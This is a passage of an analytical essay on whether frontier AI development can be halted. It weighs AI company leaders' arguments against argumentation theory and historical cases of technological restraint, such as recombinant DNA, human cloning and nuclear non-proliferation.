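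The heads of AI companies know a great deal about training models, but the claim that AI cannot be stopped is outside that field. Whether governments could agree on a halt and enforce it is a matter of diplomacy, law and inspection, and running an AI company gives nobody special authority on those subjects.

Walton also thought that the burden of proof depends on the kind of conversation people are having. When someone is trying to persuade, "we cannot stop" is a claim that needs support. In a negotiation it may only be an opening position, like a seller saying he can't go below a certain price. Companies try to persuade the public while bargaining with governments and each other, so it isn't always clear whether a given statement is meant as persuasion or bargaining.

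### A short test

Toulmin and Walton together suggest four things to ask of any statement that a technology cannot be stopped:

1. Does the speaker give grounds?
2. Do the grounds support the version claimed, with its particular actors, time span and sense of "cannot"?
3. Does the speaker say how confident they are?
4. Does the speaker say what would change their mind?

An answer to the last question is a stated defeater, a fact that would defeat the claim if true. A claim that fails the test may still be correct, but the speaker still has to support it, and a listener need not refute it before setting it aside.

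On the question about confidence, Barkett offers a good way to spot an empty hedge. A hedge is empty if the author admits uncertainty and then carries on exactly as before, without narrowing the claims that follow or raising other possibilities.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. "Because the upside of AGI is so great", the company wrote, it did not believe that society could or should stop development "forever". The size of the benefits is a good reason not to stop, but it supports "could not" only with an unstated assumption, perhaps that humanity never permanently gives up anything so valuable. The word "forever" also makes the claim very weak, because someone who wanted a fifty-year ban could agree with it.

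OpenAI attached a footnote to that sentence, and the footnote survives in a copy on the Alignment Forum, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. It lists some pieces of good luck, including that AGI seemed likely to need huge amounts of computing power, so "the world will know who is working on it". Knowing who is working on AGI would make it easier to stop, so the footnote offers material for rebutting OpenAI's own claim, apparently without OpenAI having noticed.

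Three months later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The company now described stopping as "unintuitively risky and difficult" rather than impossible. It gave four reasons: the benefits are tremendous, the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, the number of builders is rising quickly, and the technology is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". The fourth only restates the conclusion. Someone could check the other three, and OpenAI concluded from them that a halt would need "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then.

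That is a proper argument, but it is hard to reconcile with a proposal a few paragraphs earlier in the post. There OpenAI suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit AI capability to a certain rate of growth per year, backed by an international authority that could inspect any large project and track its use of computing power and energy. An authority able to enforce a low rate could presumably enforce a rate of zero. OpenAI could have replied that this would work only until superintelligence became cheap enough for small groups to build. That would make the argument about how long a halt could last, and the post gives no time span.

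*Built for broad benefit*, the June 2026 plan for OpenAI, omits the earlier claim that AI cannot be stopped. Altman and Pachocki (2026) call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape", and want an international organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The omission alone does not show that OpenAI has changed its mind about a halt, since people leave things out of plans for many reasons.

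In the plan, Altman and Pachocki take the arrival of AI for granted. They open with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s and continue, "This is happening again with AI." Rural electrification is a poor example of something unstoppable. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had mains power, because private utilities saw little profit in stringing lines to the rest, and it took a federal lending programme to connect most of them. Altman and Pachocki seem partly aware of this, since they add that the future they want "will not happen automatically".

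### Anthropic in January 2026

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues explain that Anthropic builds a technology it considers dangerous because, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This claim is conditional, though it is easy to misread as saying that powerful AI is inevitable. It commits Anthropic to a view about what would be best if powerful AI were coming regardless, but gives no grounds for thinking that it is.

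The company still acts on the condition, and calls its strategy "a calculated bet". Someone who has calculated a bet should be able to say roughly what the odds are. The constitution gives none next to this sentence and refers the reader to a separate statement of Anthropic's "core views". It warns that parts of the company's current thinking will probably look misguided later, which is honest, but it doesn't identify which parts or what might reveal the mistake.

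The fullest argument from any of these companies appeared the same month, in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, he argued, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists.

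This passes the first question easily, because it gives grounds in a sensible order and each can be challenged. Amodei also makes a different kind of claim. He writes that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computation, and that its creation was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or arguably from the control of fire. Even if that is true, it doesn't help a legislator assess a two-year delay, since several hundred thousand years passed between the control of fire and the first language model.

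Amodei also complicates his argument in the next paragraph by describing a way to slow authoritarian countries down "for a few years" without their consent, which is to deny them chips and the machines that make chips. In a footnote he says that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". So the method for building the technology is simple, but it requires scarce chips, and those who control the supply can slow their rivals. Amodei concludes only that this would allow "a slight moderation" in the pace, and he may be right that it allows no more. But he doesn't say how much slowing would count as slight, so it is hard to know what would prove him wrong.

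Elsewhere in the essay he expresses a lot of uncertainty, mostly about how fast AI will advance and whether its dangers will materialise. He also says that stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, specific enough to write rules about, would justify a change of policy. This is useful for knowing what would undermine the view that only light regulation makes sense. It has no bearing on whether AI can be stopped, because a danger can be obvious even when there is no way yet to stop it.

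Amodei criticises those who think AI will inevitably seek power for mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and says clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out to be wrong. His own case that no state can stop developing AI is also an argument about high-level incentives. Governments may well be easier to predict than AI models, but he would need to say why.

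### What changed during 2026

In June Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving tree-creature Treebeard and describes AI as advancing "at a lightning pace". The same month, Anthropic called for an option to slow down or pause. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the aim as a buffer period for safety work, with strict limitations.

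In July employees of the frontier companies joined the debate with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. The statement grants much of what Amodei had written in January. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. But the signatories then ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei had treated the lack of an enforcement mechanism as a reason to think that nobody could stop AI, while the signatories treated much the same lack as a technical and diplomatic problem to solve. Sutskever, one of the three who signed OpenAI's argument of May 2023, added a comment saying that future AI would require measures like these, but that they would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make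 things worse.

In Walton's terms, this returned the evidential burden to anyone who argued from the lack of a mechanism. Amodei partly answered in September, when he proposed slowing down and described how to coordinate it. He also said a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He was arguing that a pause would have been useless, which leaves open whether one would have been possible.

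Amodei's September essay contains one brief argument against halting AI. He wrote that not building it would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. In November he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". As worded, the reasons he attached, about authoritarian states, benefits and safety, support calling a pause undesirable but not calling it infeasible. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" states what must be prevented, whereas in the January version he had predicted what those states would do. A reader can supply that prediction, but Amodei does not repeat it in November.

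According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says later in the November essay that the United States has other ways of restraining China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If so, the competition with China leaves room for some delay, and the disagreement with people who want a pause is partly about how much. Lifland had to guess at another missing step. Because the essay seldom mentions international coordination, he thinks Amodei must be assuming that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small, but he notes that Amodei never says this.

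Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a similar line to OpenAI's 2026 plan. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body in July, modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. It would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. In September he said of Amodei's plan that the "direction is correct", though the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He also talks about AGI as something on its way: TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him on the "precious window before AGI arrives". News reports seldom include a speaker's full reasons, so it would be unfair to criticise him because these contain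 none.

The table compares the statements. The last column includes only what each speaker wrote next to the claim or in direct support of it.

| Statement | Claim about stopping | Grounds | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Society cannot and should not stop AGI "forever" | The benefits | "We do not believe" | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Stopping superintelligence is risky and difficult | Benefits, falling cost, more builders, the "technological path" | "We believe" | Nothing stated |
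| Askell and colleagues, January 2026 | None; "if powerful AI is coming regardless" | A pointer to "core views" | "A calculated bet" | Nothing specific |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Stopping or substantially slowing AI is untenable | Simple recipe, rival companies, authoritarian states, no enforcement | "Fundamentally"; creation "probably inevitable" | Evidence of danger would justify stronger rules; nothing on feasibility |
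| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | None; the world should become able to slow AI | Competition is "hard to escape" | No claim to qualify | No claim to defeat |
| Hassabis, July 2026, as Constantin reports | None; a new body could slow the industry | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Not building AI gives up its benefits or hands it to authoritarian powers | Stated without support | No hedge | Nothing stated |
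| Amodei, November 2026 | Stopping or pausing is infeasible and undesirable | Authoritarian states, benefits, safety is achievable | "I continue to think" | Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible |

Over the year, Amodei came to support slowing down and gave reasons for the change. His position on halting did not change, although the published support for it weakened. In November he added one condition that would defeat that position, and it concerns safety. Alongside these claims, he does not describe any treaty, inspection method or move by China that would lead him to think a halt feasible. Lifland's plan, on the other side of the debate, does include something similar, a condition for ending the pause.

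### Studies of the wording

Scholars who study how companies talk about AI mostly use critical discourse analysis, a family of methods for examining how wording and grammar support somebody's authority. They look for signs that a text presents a decision as a fact of nature. One sign is a metaphor from nature or history, such as a path, a tide or a sequence of Ages. Another is a sentence in which AI advances or arrives, with no mention of anyone building it. A third is a "we" that includes all of humanity and so identifies nobody in particular.

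Barkett compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long, and finds the same four moves in both. The writers say they are not prophets but make prophecies anyway; they present AI as the next step in human history; they admit there are risks but change nothing because of them; and they make their companies seem necessary without mentioning their commercial interests.

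Altman's writing offers good evidence of the historical move. He writes of a "path to the Intelligence Age", which implies that the destination is already set. He describes thousands of years of progress in which people learned to "melt sand" and turn it into computer chips, and he sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked". Barkett mistakenly calls that phrase a passive construction, but it does leave out the people who chose deep learning and paid for it. However, Altman also says that the path is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", so he does not present progress as entirely independent of human choice.

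The evidence about Amodei is weaker. Barkett mainly quotes a passage about where humanity "was already headed", but Amodei meant towards democracy and the rule of law, and he hedged the claim with "if not inevitably". He wasn't writing about whether anybody could stop AI. His January 2026 remarks about fire and the transistor would have supported Barkett's thesis much better.

In a second study, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) read the same two essays and reached a different view of Amodei's. The study looked for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina started with 32 texts by 19 powerful executives and investors, then narrowed them to 14 from 2017 to 2025, two each by the seven people who had written most on the subject. Hassabis is missing because he had published nothing that qualified.

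Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences with codes, such as one for the belief that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress, and gave each code a weight of 1 or 2. The adherence score is the weighted count of sentences in favour of the doctrine minus the weighted count against, per thousand words. The balance score is the smaller of those counts divided by their sum, so 0 is wholly one-sided and 0.5 is even. In the paper's worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences with a code of weight 2 and four with a code of weight 1, or three and two per thousand words, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. The way the text answers concerns adds 2 points, bringing the total in favour to 10. If the total against is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5/15, or about 0.33.

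Ten of the 14 texts described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Five of the seven authors scored higher on adherence in their later text than in their earlier one. Thirteen texts acknowledged risks, and in each the author then managed, justified or resolved the concern in technology's favour. Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores are rough guides, and that two texts by one person may differ only because they were written for different audiences.

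These figures don't measure how often leaders say that nobody can stop AI. The code covers both "main" and "inevitable", and someone can believe that technology is the main driver of progress while also believing that a government could ban a particular technology. The corpus also ends in early 2025, so it includes none of the 2026 statements.

But Pérez-Urbina's study is a valuable check on Barkett's. It classes *Machines of Loving Grace* as "Benign Techno-Optimism", writing that tempers its optimism by directly challenging the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. Barkett reads the same essay as presenting AGI as historically inevitable. Both used critical discourse analysis and explained their procedures carefully. When two trained readers disagree this much about one document, a journalist should hesitate to fault a company on its style alone.

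In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published an analysis that draws on executives' statements, press reports and surveys, without a fixed corpus or coding scheme. The institute argues that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI by suggesting that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will. It says this helps companies attract investment and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. It also says AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because it is too vague for anyone to contest and supposedly powerful enough to justify any cost.

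The complaint about vagueness is fair, and asking whether the grounds fit the version claimed is meant to address it. But the institute also argues that AGI is probably not close, citing a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce it. That evidence is now much weaker, because Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models were by then writing most of the code at major AI companies. In any case, whether AGI is near is a separate question from whether anyone could stop it, since a technology could be fifty years away and still be unstoppable.

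### Using the signs fairly

A reader can turn the missing agent into a practical check by rewriting the sentence with somebody in it.

| Wording | With the actors put back |
|---|---|
| "powerful AI is coming regardless", from Askell and colleagues | Other companies will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does |
| "before AGI arrives", from Hassabis in TechRadar | Before Google DeepMind or one of its rivals builds AGI |
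| "AI is advancing at a lightning pace", from Amodei | Anthropic and its competitors are improving AI very quickly |
| "deep learning worked", from Altman in Barkett | Researchers chose deep learning, investors paid to scale it up, and it worked |

The rewritten sentences may be as true as the originals, but they are easier to question. If "coming regardless" is rewritten as "other companies will build it", a reader can ask which companies, how soon, and whether they would still build it under a treaty.

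Metaphors deserve the same treatment, since they can be shorthand for something true. The genie that cannot go back in its bottle fairly describes software that thousands of people have already copied. Critics of the industry use metaphors too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50, but after the November essay he put it at 85, and he wants the driver to stop the car. Amodei also describes a journey, with a "most treacherous stretch" where people need to steer well and slow down. Häggström's comparison leaves out other cars, which stand for the competitors Amodei is worried about. The dispute is over whether those competitors would stop too, which neither metaphor can settle.

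Some statements seem to lack reasons only because they are short. Nobody can fit a warrant, its backing and a list of exceptions into one sentence, so a speaker who has made the case elsewhere may reasonably refer to it. The longer text should count if it is public, it supports the same version of the claim, and the speaker still stands by it. Amodei's "I continue to think" therefore deserves some credit for the argument he made in January. It doesn't deserve full credit, because in January he was also arguing against substantial slowing, and he has since called for a slowdown without saying which of his earlier grounds he still holds. The constitution refers readers to "core views" for its argument, and whether Anthropic has supplied that argument depends on whether the document shows that AI is coming regardless.

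An interested speaker may also be right. Oil companies have an interest in saying that the world will need oil next year, and their claim is true. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it describes and has been talking to investors about a market of 30 trillion dollars. In Walton's scheme, a critic needs such evidence to raise the question of bias, but it doesn't refute the speaker's claim. What people say also doesn't always serve their interests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as a source of danger, which he then does. And the 1,386 employees who asked for the means to slow AI down work for the companies that a slowdown would affect.

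An interest probably does the most harm when a company is deciding when to change its mind. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blogger's response to the 2023 post, imagines an oil company that promises to act once climate change becomes a real crisis. Even if the company is honest, the blogger suggests, its profits may lead it to keep waiting for a final proof that never comes. An AI company that says it would stop if safety proved impossible could keep waiting in the same way, unless it writes down beforehand which test results would count as proof.

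## Have technologies like this been stopped before?

When Amodei traced powerful AI back to the transistor and the control of fire, he was relying on a common belief that throughout history, once people could build a powerful technology, somebody did. In Toulmin's terms this belief is a warrant, an assumption that lets a speaker infer "the technology will arrive" from "the technology is feasible and valuable". There is real evidence for the belief, but most of that evidence supports a weaker claim.

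### Inventions that several people made at once

Inventors are often replaceable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a paper asking whether inventions are inevitable. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, they had found 148 cases of people independently making the same discovery or invention. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have put electric motors on railways. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, quotes their conclusion: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases. He also noticed that, since the early 19th century, scholars had independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery itself.

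The economist Matt Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that we can't judge how often people independently make the same discovery from a long list of examples, because nobody who draws up such a list also counts the discoveries that only one person made. From studies that do count them, he estimates that two teams independently reach the same result in about 2 or 3 percent of scientific papers. Formal disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only 0.02 percent for US patents.

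People often pursue the same important invention independently. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. In 105 cases (55 percent), someone else had independently described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. In 72 cases (38 percent), at least two people succeeded or came close. The legal scholar Mark Lemley makes a stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that two or more teams invent "almost all" significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's count suggests that this is an exaggeration.

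Clancy uses arithmetic to explain why an idea's importance matters. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is p each year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰. When p is 2 to 3 percent, that chance is between 54 and 67 percent, so an ordinary idea could easily stay lost for a generation. When p is 10 percent, a rate he uses to illustrate a more important idea, the chance is 12 percent.

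Powerful AI is clearly one of the important ideas, so this evidence supports a company's claim that others would probably develop it if the company didn't. It gives much less support to the claim that nobody could stop the whole field, because it shows little about what happens when governments forbid the work to everyone. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel independently, but no government was trying to stop them. Potter's sample also includes only inventions that somebody made, so a technology that everyone had given up could not appear in it.

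Merton attached a condition in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, where he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Money, law and professional disapproval can draw that attention elsewhere. Clancy gives an example from the Cold War, when Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact and worked on different things. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

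Kelly also argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* that some trends in technology hold steady "despite attempts to shift them". His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But chipmakers spent decades and enormous sums trying to keep that trend going, so its steadiness is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had tried to stop it.

### The completion conjecture

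The most careful version of the belief that a powerful technology cannot be stopped is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposes that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease".

The condition concerns science as a whole, so a ban on one line of research would leave it satisfied. Bostrom explains that researchers might still reach the banned capability by an indirect route, or that general progress in instruments and understanding might make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough. This is a serious argument against a permanent ban on AI. If chips keep improving for other purposes, a small group may one day be able to afford a training run that only a giant company can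 afford today.

Bostrom also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though the rest of science carried on. A lasting, successful ban would be an example of the second. So anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that a permanent ban must fail is assuming what they need to show.

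The conjecture also gives no dates, so it would be equally true whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or 2528. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force at the time. A legislator could therefore accept the conjecture and these qualifications and still vote for a ten-year delay.

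### Technologies that people gave up or put off

Restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and attractive to someone. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, lists many possible cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network. Maas finds that the motives varied widely. Some governments thought a technology would not work or would cost too much, and others were distracted by infighting. In a few cases, they seem to have worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

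In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace lists valuable civilian technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and much medical research. She writes that from the 1970s to the 2000s the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. She also points to the delay in developing penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

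Penicillin is good evidence for that conclusion, but it is not a case of restraint, because nobody decided to hold the drug back. Maas also includes the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving, which appeared in 1733 after people had been weaving for five thousand years. Delays like these are common. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose ingredients existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them. Such delays are evidence that demand doesn't always produce a technology quickly, but they don't show that people can refuse one they have already noticed and want.

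Some of the other entries are doubtful. Maas mentions a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but historians of the period have found that the authorities regulated guns without abolishing them, and that farmers kept many to protect their crops.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, it counts a technology as a "resisted temptation" only if concerns about harms that would not soon affect the decision-maker outweighed the incentive to pursue it. By 2023 it had investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. It estimates that geoengineering could be worth between 1 and 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century, and that not running infection trials for Covid-19 vaccines led to the loss of a similar sum and at least 100,000 lives.

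The people making the decision would have received very little of those benefits, which would have gone mostly to the rest of the world. An ethics board that approves a trial is blamed if a volunteer dies but gets no credit for the people who live because a vaccine came sooner, so it has little incentive to approve one. AI companies have a stronger incentive to go ahead, because they can keep a large share of what they earn from a better model.

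### Four cases

Biologists stopped some genetic experiments in the 1970s, but only for a short time. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that would resist antibiotics or spread cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the laboratories it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made with recombinant DNA.

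An essay in The Guardian cites this as a case of people restraining a valuable technology, which is fair if restraint includes making it safer. But it would be a poor precedent for a long halt, because the scientists paused for seven months and always meant to resume. They succeeded partly because there were so few of them. Most knew each other, relied on the same public funding and wanted to publish, so a laboratory had little to gain by breaking the agreement.

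Human reproductive cloning, by contrast, appears to have been stopped so far. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened a treaty against cloning human beings for signature, and many countries later passed their own bans. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, although Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned two macaques, which means that cloning primates is no longer impossible.

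Grace thinks that altering human reproduction would make countries more competitive, and finds it notable that so few have tried. That may be true of genetic enhancement, but cloning offers much less. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, most infertile couples have better options, and a government that cloned its best scientists would wait decades to see whether the clones became good scientists too. A clinic could hide the laboratory work, but anyone who wanted fame for it would have to reveal the child. In China, He Jiankui similarly announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and he went to prison for the editing.

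Countries had a much stronger incentive to build nuclear weapons. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were five, or seven counting Israel's undeclared weapons and India's 1974 test. Today there are nine. Maas reports that countries undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten countries are known to have built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. If each programme belonged to a different country, 21 to 28 of them ended without a weapon.

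Kennedy's forecast included a condition, "unless we are successful", and his successors worked to meet it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, inspectors visited reactors, and the United States protected some allies and threatened to abandon others if they built a bomb. The forecast described what he thought would happen if governments did nothing, so it was not exactly wrong.

Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to halt AI, but those weapons already existed. Nobody prevented the first bomb, or stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands more. Countries without a bomb could also rely on an ally's for protection. If the danger comes from superintelligence existing at all, limiting it to nine countries, the number that now have nuclear weapons, would not help much.

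The newest case is mirror life. Proteins and DNA can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other, and every known organism uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody make one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

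The researchers objected to making mirror bacteria early, when no company depended on the capability and they thought it was at least ten years away. They also gave up relatively little, since they saw no need to restrict the mirror-image molecules that might make useful drugs. The case is only two years old, and the restraint won't be tested until a mirror bacterium is easy to make.

| Technology | Incentive to go ahead | How visible the work is | Result so far |
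|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Strong in science, soon strong in business | High: few laboratories, shared funders | Some experiments delayed for months, then redirected into safer methods |
| Human reproductive cloning | Weak | Low in the laboratory, high once a child is born | Halted for almost 30 years |
| Nuclear weapons in more countries | Strong, but weaker for protected allies | Fairly high: reactors, enrichment plants and tests | Slowed and limited |
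| Mirror life | Weak for whole organisms | Fairly low: a small field, but ordinary laboratories | Renounced before anyone could do it |
| Frontier AI | Very strong, with revenue at every stage | High for large training runs, low for new ideas | Companies have paused for weeks |

None of the four examples combines a very strong incentive to develop the technology with a complete halt. Frontier AI has the strong incentive, and its developers earn money long before they reach superintelligence, whereas a partly built nuclear weapon is useless. Maas acknowledges that projects have been easier to abandon when they had a long, uncertain path with no profitable steps along the way, a single institution in charge, or a hostile public, and that AI has these features weakly or not at all. AI development is relatively visible, though, because a data centre that uses as much power as a city is harder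 to hide than a cloning clinic.

### Why the record is hard to read

Restraint looks rarer than it was, partly because people remember the technologies that were built. A weapon that a committee cancelled in 1962 becomes, as Maas puts it, one of history's "obscure footnotes", and many cancelled projects probably left no public record. People who do come across one may discount it as an example of restraint, assuming that it would never have worked and that its builders would have pressed on if they had thought it could.

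Researchers who collect cases of restraint introduce the opposite bias, because they go looking for such cases. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes a search for actors who had a strong incentive and either held back or "showed hesitation or caution". That criterion is broad, since almost every technology has made somebody hesitate. Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more analysis. Clancy's complaint about lists of multiple inventions also applies here, because nobody has counted the attractive technologies that people did not resist.

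A fairer test would start with a list of technologies that experts in, say, 1960 thought both feasible and tempting, and count how many had arrived by 1980, by 2000 and by now. Kennedy's forecast is one small test of this kind, and its result counts against the view that such technologies are inevitable. But it is only one forecast, and a forecast about a different technology might have supported that view.

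Nobody has cloned a person so far, but a clinic could announce tomorrow that it has, so history can't prove that a halt is permanent. It can't prove that a technology is unstoppable either, because when one attempt to stop it fails, others remain untried. Grace describes a common "bad mental habit" of treating a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. If the question is whether a coalition could delay frontier training by two years, thirty years without a cloned child counts as a full success, even if one is born the year after.

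In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, Maas writes that the record should make people "slightly more optimistic" about restraint, but that it doesn't show restraint would be easy or wise in the case of AI. That seems about right. It is false that powerful technologies always arrive within any particular decade, and nobody has tested whether they all arrive eventually. But someone who wants to halt AI can't point to a case in which people gave up something so profitable for so long.

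### Can anyone predict what people will invent?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that there was a reason in logic why claims about the long run must fail. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow.
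3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step is the controversial one. Describing a future discovery in full would mean making it now, so nobody can forecast its content. But people can sometimes predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. An engineer in 1980 could have said with some confidence that chips would be much faster in 1990, but could not have drawn the design of a 1990 chip. Most forecasts about AI also predict that a problem will be solved without saying how.

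Popper accepted that economists could predict what would happen under certain conditions, but he objected to prophecies about where history as a whole was going. He could have accepted "Companies will build superintelligence within ten years unless governments stop them" as a prediction worth testing, but "Somebody will build it whatever anyone does" is much closer to the prophecies he objected to. His argument is also a problem for people who want a long halt. They need to know that nobody will find a way to train dangerous models on a few ordinary computers, and that depends on discoveries no one has made yet.

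In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, ask what someone would have to show to predict that AI will transform society. They find that the prediction requires arguing that intelligence without biology is possible and that we could recognise it, that the process of historical change will stay much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Calling the outcome inevitable requires certainty about all three claims. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73 percent sure that all three are true, which is a good reason to expect transformation but well short of the certainty needed to call it inevitable.

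Fisher and Severini also distrust forecasts based on curves. A curve can fit the past very well and still leave out whatever is about to change. The historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling, turned this into a law of acceleration, and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Curves have misled sceptics too. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

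Some of the burden they describe has lightened since they wrote. They discussed at length economists who doubted that AI would ever speed up its own improvement. By July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* reported that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Very few people who follow the subject still doubt that machines can do intellectual work.

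Fisher and Severini asked whether AI will transform society if people keep developing it, not whether anyone could stop it. Many of the people who most firmly expect superintelligence, such as Lifland, are also trying to get governments to delay it. Fisher and Severini suspect that if AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

### The pauses of 2026

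Until this year the discussion depended on analogies with other technologies. Then AI companies began to stop some of their own work.

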